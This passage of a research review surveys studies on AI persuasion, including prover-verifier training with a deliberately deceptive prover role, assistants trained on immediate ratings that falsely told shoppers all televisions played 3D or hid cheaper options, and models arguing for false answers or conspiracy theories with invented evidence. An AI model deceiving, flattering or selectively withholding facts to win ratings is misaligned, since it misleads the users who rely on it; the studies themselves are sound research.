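Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

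Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model as a checker. They trained the larger model to play two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the checker and in the other role for wrong solutions that convinced the checker. Between rounds, they retrained the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people judged the helpful role's solutions more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, though less often than when the researchers rewarded correctness alone.

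In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, wrong solutions from the deceptive role became harder for people to catch. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), trains a separate model to rewrite finished solutions so they are easier to check, but leaves tests with people to future work.

### Ratings given before people know the outcome

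Developers often collect ratings immediately after an answer, before the person finds out whether it was right. Two later studies tested models trained on such ratings, but neither included questions about people's beliefs.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used training data from real people. About 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated model answers in 2023, and the researchers used these ratings to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In September 2025, 530 of the same people talked with versions from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained versions. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the trained versions scored 0.50 points higher. People also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after the researchers accounted for length.

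This supports one step in the argument that RLHF misleads people, which is that training on people's ratings can make a model more agreeable. The conversations covered values, controversies and emotional wellbeing, among other topics, and had no answer key, so Kirk and colleagues can't tell whether the extra agreement left anyone with a false belief. The "before" version had also already been through Meta's own preference training, so the comparison shows the effect of additional preference training.

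Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether models give better advice if raters learn the outcome of the advice before rating it. They trained shopping assistants in two ways. With immediate feedback, the rater judged the assistant right after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the rater first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the feature they needed. A larger model played both the customer and the rater during training. In a separate check, this model chose the same one of two shops as most human participants in all ten scenarios.

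In one example, a simulated customer needed a television that could play 3D movies. The assistant had information that two of the three televisions could, but none about whether the third, which was the cheapest, could. After training on immediate feedback, it told the customer that all three could, and the customer bought the cheapest. After training on hindsight feedback, it said that the third television's specifications didn't mention 3D and recommended the cheaper of the two suitable ones.

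In the human study, 200 people each shopped with one of the two assistants. They received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the assistant about them. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it, and everyone rated the assistant again. The researchers also calculated a benefit score, which was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

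| Average result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the difference. People who bought unsuitable products knew what they needed, so they had probably believed something false about the products. But Liang and colleagues measured purchases and satisfaction rather than beliefs, and some of these buyers may have guessed.

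The study also had no group that used the assistant from before training. It therefore shows that people did worse with the assistant trained on immediate feedback than with the one trained on hindsight feedback, but not that training on immediate feedback made the assistant worse. Tests with simulated customers did show a decline during training. Because participants all chose from prewritten replies in only ten scenarios, a few unusual replies could have had a large effect on the results.

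Hindsight feedback can still reward an assistant for leaving out information. One simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. After training on hindsight feedback, the assistant described the $950 dishwasher as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and would have found that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. The benefit score used in the human study would give this purchase 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81, even though the customer had a false belief about the alternatives.

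### What a decisive repeat would need

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have corrected the faults that Chandna and colleagues found and then repeated the experiment with people. A convincing repeat would train several copies of a current model, all with access to the full text. One group would be trained with a reward model that could also read the text, a second with a reward model that couldn't, and a third with rewards for actual correctness. If false positives rose only in the second group, the reward model's lack of the text would be the cause. If they also rose in the first, ordinary RLHF would be a more likely cause.

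Each group would need several training runs, because a single run might happen to produce an unusually persuasive style. The reward models should learn from ratings that people gave under normal working conditions, so that the training includes the mistakes real raters make.

The repeat would also need many more questions. If each version gives about 100 wrong answers and each answer is judged once, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives only if the rise is about 20 points or more. Detecting a 10-point rise with the same probability takes about 390 wrong answers per version. A model that is right 72% of the time must answer about 1,400 questions to make that many mistakes, and more if the study uses only questions that both versions get wrong.

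Finally, the researchers should vary how long people have to judge each answer. Giving people three minutes with a long passage reasonably approximates how a hurried user reads, but a lawyer checking a contract may spend an hour. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or greater expertise would have kept people from accepting the wrong answers.

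## Testing whether a conversation corrects a false belief

The evaluators who judged answers from before and after RLHF had no prior opinion about the stories or programs, but in ordinary life many people start a conversation already believing something false. To find out whether a model can change their minds, researchers measure the belief, have the model argue against it and measure it again. Costello and colleagues did this in a 2024 study of conspiracy theories, and many later experiments copied their design.

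### How the experiment works

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded participants who rated it below 50.

The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo and 40% to chat with it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking with an AI. For conversations about the theory, the researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was unsupported. These conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards, all participants rated the sentence again.

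The paper reported results for 2,190 believers in two experiments. The team corrected the data after *Science* attached its notice. Besides the inconsistent screening, the public dataset contained stray rows from a code-merging error, according to Phelan. The September 2026 version of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* has 2,094 people who passed the screening, and the main analyses use 2,044 of them. In the corrected data, belief still falls by about 20%. The more detailed figures in the 2024 paper predate this correction. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

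### How far belief fell, and for whom

Belief fell more among people who discussed their theory than among those who had the unrelated chat, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. Those who discussed their theory lost 21% and 19% of their starting belief, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. Participants in the first experiment first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which may have put theories into their minds. The second experiment left out this list, so it can't explain the whole effect.

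The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Both times, average belief in the theory was about the same as immediately after the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations also lowered belief among strong believers, but by less on some measures. Among people who gave their theory the top rating for importance to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points relative to the control group, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 11.4. Among those who believed nearly all of the 15 well-known theories, the drop was 9.1 points. Belief fell more among people with more trust in AI and in institutions. The conversations therefore worked less well on some of the people who are probably hardest to reach by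 other means.

All of these people had signed up to take online surveys for money, and random assignment doesn't make them resemble people who organize their social lives around a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the conversations would work on active members of conspiracy groups. They also ran the experiment with participants from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents mostly do commercial surveys and are less attentive. Belief fell by 11.0 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, so the effect doesn't require unusually diligent volunteers.

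### Whether less belief means more accuracy

Someone who comes to believe a false theory less has become more accurate, but may still be far from the truth. If ratings are treated as probabilities, a person whose belief in a false theory falls by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, improves their Brier score from 0.64 to 0.41. That is a large gain, but someone who simply answered 50% would do better, with a score of 0.25. In the first experiment, 27.4% of people who discussed their theory with the model ended up rating it below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the people who discussed their theory still leaned toward it or were undecided.

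People could also give up a false theory but pick up false facts from the model. A professional fact-checker assessed all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in example conversations on 11 common types of theory, and rated 127 (99.2%) true, one misleading and none false. With only 128 claims checked, the real rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3%, or higher if the examples were unusually good. The check also covered only what the model said, and a model instructed to argue one side may leave out facts that favor the other.

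The argument that less belief means more accuracy also depends on the theories being false. A model screened participants' descriptions for whether they were conspiracy theories, not whether they were true. In about 1.2% of cases (roughly 26 people), the theory was unambiguously true, such as one about MK-Ultra, the CIA program that ran secret experiments on people. In these cases, belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the plausible range was from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

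The researchers also report that the effect on true theories differed from the effect on the others by 20.6 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 33. This range is surprisingly narrow, since a difference between two estimates is rarely more certain than the estimates themselves. The researchers probably assumed that ratings vary as much among the few people who named true theories as among the many who named other theories. The result is only weak evidence that the conversations left true beliefs alone, because so few people named true theories.

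The experiment included too few true theories to show whether the model helps people find the truth or weakens whatever belief it argues against. The difference matters because talking with a model can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, as Costello and colleagues found in 2026 when they had models promote them.

The effect on other theories is ambiguous for the same reason. Average belief in 15 well-known false theories fell by 3.1 points after the conversation and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, belief among those who had the conversation was still 2.5 points below where it had started. People may have become better at telling true theories from false ones, or more doubtful of conspiracies in general. The list also included three true theories, but three well-documented cases are a narrow test of whether people had also begun to doubt real conspiracies.

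### Ruling out a general softening of opinion

People may hold any strong opinion less firmly after discussing it for several minutes. Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested this with beliefs about money in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*. Each participant discussed two statements with a chatbot: their most strongly held financial misconception and their most strongly held neutral statement, which had no objectively correct answer. They rated both from −100 to 100.

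Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement. The scale is twice as long as the one in the conspiracy studies, so 30 points here is equivalent to about 15 there. The gap was 17.7 points when the researchers accounted for how strongly people initially believed each statement. A general softening of beliefs would have affected both statements, so it can't explain the difference. The drop in belief in the misconception was still present ten days later.

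Neutral statements can't show what would happen to a strongly held true belief, though. Suppose an investor is sure that spreading money across many companies is safer than putting it all into one. A chatbot instructed to argue against this might weaken the belief as much as it would weaken a false one. To rule that out, the researchers would need a third statement that was true and that participants strongly believed.

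On average, belief in the misconceptions moved toward zero but did not turn into disagreement. If zero means a 50% probability, someone who moved from +60 to 0 went from 80% to 50%, and their Brier score improved from 0.64 to 0.25. They are closer to the truth but still don't know that the misconception is wrong, which may matter when they decide whether to sell during a crash. An average near zero could also result from some people reversing their view while others barely moved.

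### Conversations that people would not choose to have

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to change the participant's mind. Ross and colleagues also tested a chatbot without that instruction. In their second study, one group talked with a chatbot that tried to correct their misconception, and a second group talked with one that only discussed it. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, and a fourth did an unrelated task. The researchers counted a belief as entrenched if it grew stronger by at least 5 points.

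| What participants did | Change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief became entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with a chatbot told to correct them | −49 points | about 8% |
| Talked with a chatbot told only to discuss the belief | +2 points (could be chance) | about 28% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | +1 point (could be chance) | about 20% |
| Did an unrelated task | – | about 11% |

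The chatbot that only discussed the misconception did not improve average accuracy and left more people more confident in their mistake. One possible reason is that the model's answers about misconceptions were inconsistent. The researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with ten common misconceptions and their correct counterparts. Its ratings of some misconceptions ranged from disagreement to agreement, and several averaged out as agreement. The model may therefore agree with a user who mentions such a belief in passing.

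The debunking experiments are evidence of what a model can do when someone sets it up to correct a particular belief, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when believers use a chatbot as they please. Believers also have to be willing to talk to a debunking chatbot, and Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would be. If one believer in ten had such a conversation and responded as participants in the first experiment did, average belief among all believers would fall by about 1.7 points instead of 16.8.

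In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people found a model less persuasive when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. They were also 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

### What does the persuading

A conversation with a model provides evidence, attention and a polite partner. *Just the Facts* tested which of these matters by varying GPT-4's instructions across eight groups with about 1,300 people in total. Belief still fell when the model offered information without trying to persuade, and when participants were told to debate the model. The effect disappeared in only one group, where the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's reasoning and evidence. In the 2024 study, a participant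 who had been wondering about the Illuminati wrote that this was the first response they had ever received that made logical sense.

Evidence here means whatever the model presents as evidence. The experiment shows that people respond to specific, relevant claims, but it doesn't show that the claims have to be true to have an effect.

People might also change their minds because they are talking with a machine, which has no political party and won't judge them for it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk with GPT-4o and told some of them that they were talking with an expert. About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and being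 told that they were talking with an expert made no detectable difference.

No group in this experiment had an unrelated chat, so some of the 10-point fall may be regression to the mean, which would affect both labels equally. The comparison between labels is weakened because only 45% of those who had supposedly talked with an expert clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. More people also dropped out when they expected an expert (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), although the result held when the researchers assumed that dropouts hadn't changed their minds.

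Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, reached a different conclusion. They recruited 554 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The researchers reasoned that such theories matter more to people's lives than the Kennedy assassination, the most common topic in the 2024 study. Belief fell by 7.1 points when participants knew they were talking with an AI, Claude Sonnet 4, and by 12.9 when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. In a control group that chatted about the fire department, belief rose by 0.8 points. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI.

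The deception was more elaborate than in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues. The human characters had backstories, replied after a delay, made spelling mistakes and were available only during office hours. Even so, 87 people doubted that they were talking with a person, and the researchers excluded them. Excluding them undoes part of the randomization, because people who see through a false identity may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers did not remove the equivalent people from the AI group.

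The effect of this exclusion could be large. About 182 people remained in the group that believed in a human partner. If the 87 excluded people had not changed their minds at all, the average fall for everyone assigned to that group would have been

(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 ≈ 8.7 points

The human label's advantage would then be 1.7 points instead of 5.9. If the excluded people had changed their beliefs as much as those in the AI group, the advantage would be about 4 points. The two experiments' results may therefore differ less than they appear to. In both, people who knew they were talking with an AI still came to doubt their theories, so the effect doesn't depend on concealing the AI.

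The level of a model's explanations also affects how well they correct misconceptions. In the third study by Ross and colleagues, a chatbot that matched its explanations to people's financial knowledge reduced their misconceptions by 54 points on the 200-point scale. When its explanations were below their level, the reduction was 29 points smaller, and people found the chatbot less competent. Explanations above people's level made no clear difference.

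### Beliefs tied to politics and prejudice

Theories about elections or ethnic groups might be harder to correct, because giving them up can mean disagreeing with one's own side. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In two experiments before the 2024 election, a model argued against each person's claim, either with information that addressed it directly or with arguments fitted to the person's values. Both approaches reduced confidence in the claim compared with an unrelated conversation and with a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Appealing to people's values worked no better than giving them information.

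The strongest deniers changed their minds the most, which is encouraging, but they also had the most room to change, and their scores were the most likely to drift back toward the average. For comparison, the 2024 study found that belief in theories about fraud in that election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group, with a plausible range of 5.5 to 15.7.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar experiment from January 2025 with 1,224 adults in the United States. Each had rated above 50 at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to talk them out of it. Another talked with Claude about working from home. A third also talked with Claude about working from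 home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the group that had only the unrelated conversation, and by 9.3 points more than in the group that read the warning. The warning alone therefore accounts for a drop of about 4 points. Because the warning makes the researchers' wishes obvious without offering counterevidence, it also serves as a check on demand effects. Several minutes of argument may put more pressure on people than one message, but the comparison still makes it hard to attribute most of the fall to politeness. The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly.

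Rabb and colleagues surveyed 896 of these people again about five weeks later. Their main estimate is that only 49% of the original effect remained. In the debunking group, average belief had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 after it, and was now 70.3, so 80% of the fall had lasted. The main estimate is lower largely because belief in the control group had also drifted down by then. Without a control group, the correction would have looked more durable than it was. The debunking group's average belief was also still much closer to "probably true" than to "probably false".

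### Theories about events that are still unfolding

A model can draw on decades of rebuttals to old conspiracy theories, but in the days after a shooting, few facts are available and nobody has yet written the rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

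The Trump study had 789 participants, and the researchers analyzed the 472 who suspected a conspiracy. The Kirk study had 1,982, of whom 1,042 suspected one. Half of the participants talked with a model (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the Trump study and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Kirk study) that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information about the event, and the rest debated cats and dogs with the model. The table shows how the debunking conversation changed people's ratings, in points out of 100, compared with each alternative.

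| Rating | Trump, vs. unrelated chat | Trump, vs. fact list | Kirk, vs. unrelated chat | Kirk, vs. fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in their own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| There are hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

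*Could be due to chance.

People's belief in their own theories fell about half as much as in the 2024 study. The fact list moved these beliefs by only 1 or 2 points. Everyone got the same list, whereas the model could respond to each person's reasons. So the conversation's advantage may come from fitting the evidence to the person or from the back-and-forth, and these experiments can't separate the two.

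In the Trump study, 32 people left during the debunking conversation, compared with three in the unrelated chat and none of those who read the fact list. The researchers counted the beliefs of those who left as unchanged. Under the least favorable assumptions about who left, the debunking conversation still had an advantage over the unrelated chat for people's own theories, but its advantage over the fact list was no longer certain.

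The Gemini models made fewer appeals to evidence and logic in conversations about the Trump shooting than in those about older theories, and more often reminded people that the facts were still uncertain. In the Kirk study, the model relied more on facts, but in 34 conversations it told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data predated his death. Someone in such a conversation could give up a conspiracy theory and still come away misinformed about the event itself.

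It is also harder to say whether these people became more accurate. There was no reliable account to check their beliefs against at the time, and the Trump gunman's motives were still unclear when the researchers wrote their paper. The statement about "hidden or undisclosed factors" is especially hard to score, because investigators have almost certainly not disclosed everything they know a few days after a shooting, and a person who agrees with it may be right. A fall in this rating shows that people became less suspicious, which may or may not have been justified.

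The researchers then tested whether the conversations made people less receptive to theories about later events. Two months after the Trump shooting, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about this second attempt. Those who had been in the debunking group had about half the odds of the other participants of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it. For example, if 40% of the other participants thought this, about 26% of the debunking group would. The researchers had not registered the Trump study in advance, so they had more freedom in choosing what to analyze.

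The follow-up to the Kirk study was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. About a month after the experiment, 872 believers answered questions about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Suspicion about the shooting was only 0.5 points lower in the debunking group, with a plausible range from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Agreement with other popular conspiracy claims was 3.3 points lower, but when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up, this gap shrank to 2.3 points and could have been due to chance.

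A separate analysis tested whether people whose beliefs about Kirk had fallen further were also less suspicious later. About 12% of each person's change was still visible in their beliefs about the church shooting, and 19% in their beliefs about the other claims. But the size of the fall was not randomly assigned, so someone who was already growing less suspicious could show both changes even if the conversation did not cause the second.

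Not all of the other claims have a clear answer either. One was that governments conceal their role in harmful acts against their own citizens, and the CIA's drug experiments are a documented case. A person who came to doubt this claim along with the rest would have become less conspiratorial but, on that point, less accurate.

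## Testing a model that argues for true and for false answers

In a debunking experiment, the model always argues for the side that is probably true. People may change their minds because the evidence favors that side, or because the model could have persuaded them of either side. Costello and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart in their 2024 study of conspiracy theories, because no participant talked with a model that argued for a conspiracy theory.

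Researchers choose at random which answer the model argues for. For each question, about half the listeners hear a case for the right answer and the rest hear a case for the wrong one. The listeners in the two groups are alike on average and the questions are the same, so any difference in persuasion comes from whether the answer the model argued for is true. If the model picked its own side, comparing its right answers with its wrong ones would partly compare easy questions with hard ones, because models tend to do well on questions that people also find easy.

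The *truth advantage* is the model's greater success when it argues for the truth. To calculate it, researchers also need to know how people answer without a persuader:

gain = accuracy with a truthful persuader − accuracy alone

loss = accuracy alone − accuracy with a misleading persuader

truth advantage = gain − loss

Without a baseline from people who answer alone, a study can greatly overstate how much more persuasive true arguments are than false ones. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when it argued for that one, a gap of 43 points. But people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, so there was already a gap of 40 points without any persuasion.

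### Paid persuaders and paid listeners

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The other 354 were persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The researchers randomly assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Claude. For each question, they also randomly decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

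One of the true-or-false statements was that Luther is the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. His first name was Martin, but Claude, arguing that the statement was true, told a quiz taker that Martin was a middle name. When asked for evidence, Claude described a monastery register that listed him as "Brother Luther". Human persuaders also made things up. One said that Charles Darwin's ship was called the Terrier, after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog, and claimed to have read Darwin's letters to the captain.

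| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Person, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Person, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude was more persuasive than people who had money at stake, especially when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 3.5 percentage points more often than a person's when the advice was right, and 10.3 points more often when it was wrong. The 3.5-point lead shrank to 2.7 points when the researchers left out the 12 easiest questions, and could then have been due to chance.

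The chats with Claude also made people more confident without making them more accurate overall. Averaged over chats where Claude argued for the true answer and chats where it argued for a false one, people who talked with Claude got about 69% of the questions right, compared with 70% for those working alone. Their average confidence was 79%, compared with 67% for those working alone.

### Why people followed good advice and still got questions wrong

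People followed a truthful Claude 88.6% of the time but were right only 82.4% of the time, even though everyone who follows a persuader arguing for the right answer should be correct. The forecasting questions almost certainly explain the difference. On those, following a "truthful" persuader meant betting that a recent trend would continue, so people who followed it were wrong whenever the trend didn't continue.

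The paper's other figures fit this explanation. On the trivia and "illusion" questions, which had known answers, people followed a truthful Claude 94.0% of the time. Forecasts made up about a third of the quiz, so the overall figures imply that people followed Claude on about 78% of the forecasts and were right on about 59%:

followed: ⅔ × 94.0% + ⅓ × 78% ≈ 88.6%

correct: ⅔ × 94.0% + ⅓ × 59% ≈ 82.4%

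Some of the "truthful" persuasion in the quiz therefore steered people to wrong answers, and some of the "deceptive" persuasion steered them to right ones. This makes both of Claude's effects look smaller than they were. Without the forecasts, the gain was about 14 points and the loss about 19.

### Whether the truth had an advantage

Claude raised participants' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for true answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for false ones, so its truth advantage was −2.9 points. With this many participants, the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with a small advantage for either truth or falsehood. The truth advantage for human persuaders was exactly zero.

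Other measures lead to different conclusions. As a share of the room available for improvement or harm, the gain in accuracy from a truthful Claude was about twice the loss from a misleading one. A third measure is the odds of being right, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For people answering alone, the odds were 70.2 / 29.8 = 2.36. A truthful Claude roughly doubled them to 4.68, and a misleading Claude roughly halved them to 1.23.

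Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 that replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone got 75.3% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for right answers and fell to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones.

| Measure | Claude: gain | Claude: loss | DeepSeek: gain | DeepSeek: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12.2 | 15.1 | 8.3 | 17.5 |
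| Share of available room | 41% | 22% | 34% | 23% |
| Odds of being right | multiplied by 2.0 | divided by 1.9 | multiplied by 1.7 | divided by 2.2 |

The truth has an advantage with both models when belief change is measured as a share of the available room, but with neither when it is measured in percentage points. On the odds scale, Claude is about equally persuasive for true and false answers, and DeepSeek is more persuasive for false ones. Percentage points are needed to estimate how many extra mistakes people will make. The other two measures are better suited to comparing the strength of true and false arguments, but they also disagree with each other. In the student experiment by Jones and colleagues, people began near 50%, where the measures largely agree, and the truth had no clear advantage.

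The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the people in the first study, using only the trivia and illusion questions. DeepSeek was more persuasive than people when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% compared with 28.2%). When it argued for right answers, its lead was about two percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the one with Claude.

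### How often a model has to be right

The percentage points can also be used to estimate when talking with a persuasive model does more good than harm. Suppose that a model argues confidently for whichever answer it thinks is right, and that it is right with probability *p*. If its effects match Claude's in the quiz, the average change in accuracy is

12.2*p* − 15.1(1 − *p*)

The change in accuracy is zero when *p* = 15.1 / 27.3, or about 55%. A model right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by about 9.5 points, and one right 30% of the time would lower it by about 6.9 points.

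People in the quiz, who were right 70% of the time on their own, did no worse with a model that was right only 55% of the time. They often rejected its wrong answers because they already knew the right ones, and they accepted most of its good advice. If they had followed it blindly, their accuracy would have dropped to 55%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the questions and the model. Without the 12 easiest questions it falls to 42%, and with DeepSeek's figures it rises to 68%. The formula also assumes the size of each effect doesn't change with *p*. In the quiz, the persuader argued for the wrong answer half the time, and people had reason to be wary. If a model is nearly always right, its users will probably come to trust it, and its rare mistakes could mislead a larger share of them than Claude misled in the quiz.

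### What made Claude persuasive

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and it used longer sentences and harder words. People used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the two models did, while the models used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally".

Liu and colleagues analyzed five features of the text together. Only words of certainty, such as "absolutely", clearly helped to explain Claude's lead over people, and they accounted for about 1.4 points of it. This is weak evidence that the words caused part of the lead, because the researchers didn't vary the wording at random and persuaders who use such words may differ in other ways too. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude did but was less persuasive.

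Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People may have become less willing to follow Claude after noticing that it was wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude on 72.6% of questions before they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, and on 60.5% afterward. Well-informed people have this experience more often, which could explain part of the difference. But the same would be true of people with human partners, whose willingness to follow advice hardly changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

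Knowing that the partner was a machine doesn't seem to explain this. About 91% of those who talked with Claude thought their partner was an AI, but so did 51% of those who talked with a person. In that second group, people who thought their partner was an AI followed its advice about as often as those who thought it was human. Liu and colleagues suggest that the style of the messages matters more than whether people believe an AI wrote them, though they note that this comparison had too few people to be conclusive.

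### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Quiz questions about Luther or Darwin's ship don't matter much to most people. Costello and colleagues' 2026 paper used the same approach with conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, average belief before the conversation was 55 out of 100, so people had nearly as much room to move up as down, which largely avoids the problem that complicates the quiz results.

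The researchers had a model with web search fact-check the theories. It rated 91% as false, 2% as true, and the rest in between, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to lie.

| Experiment | Belief change, arguing for the theory | Belief change, arguing against it | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
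|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it. The small differences between the rises and falls in belief went in opposite directions in the two experiments and could be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference in the second experiment, where standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to.

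Belief changes of similar size can affect accuracy by different amounts. If someone starts with 55% belief in a false theory and moves by the average amount in the first experiment, a rise to 68.6% worsens their Brier score by 0.168, while a fall to 42.9% improves it by 0.118. The score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so a model that is equally persuasive in both directions can do more harm than good on this measure.

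The changes were also distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small rise. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, but led a smaller number to largely abandon one. The rating scale may account for part of this difference, because someone who starts at 65 has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by 40.

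People also liked the misleading model better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against their theory. They found it more informative and more collaborative, and no more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading kind. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite direction for the pooled ratings, apparently by mistake, since the abstract and the separate results for the first two experiments all favor the misleading model. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward it for promoting conspiracy theories.

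### Misleading people with accurate claims

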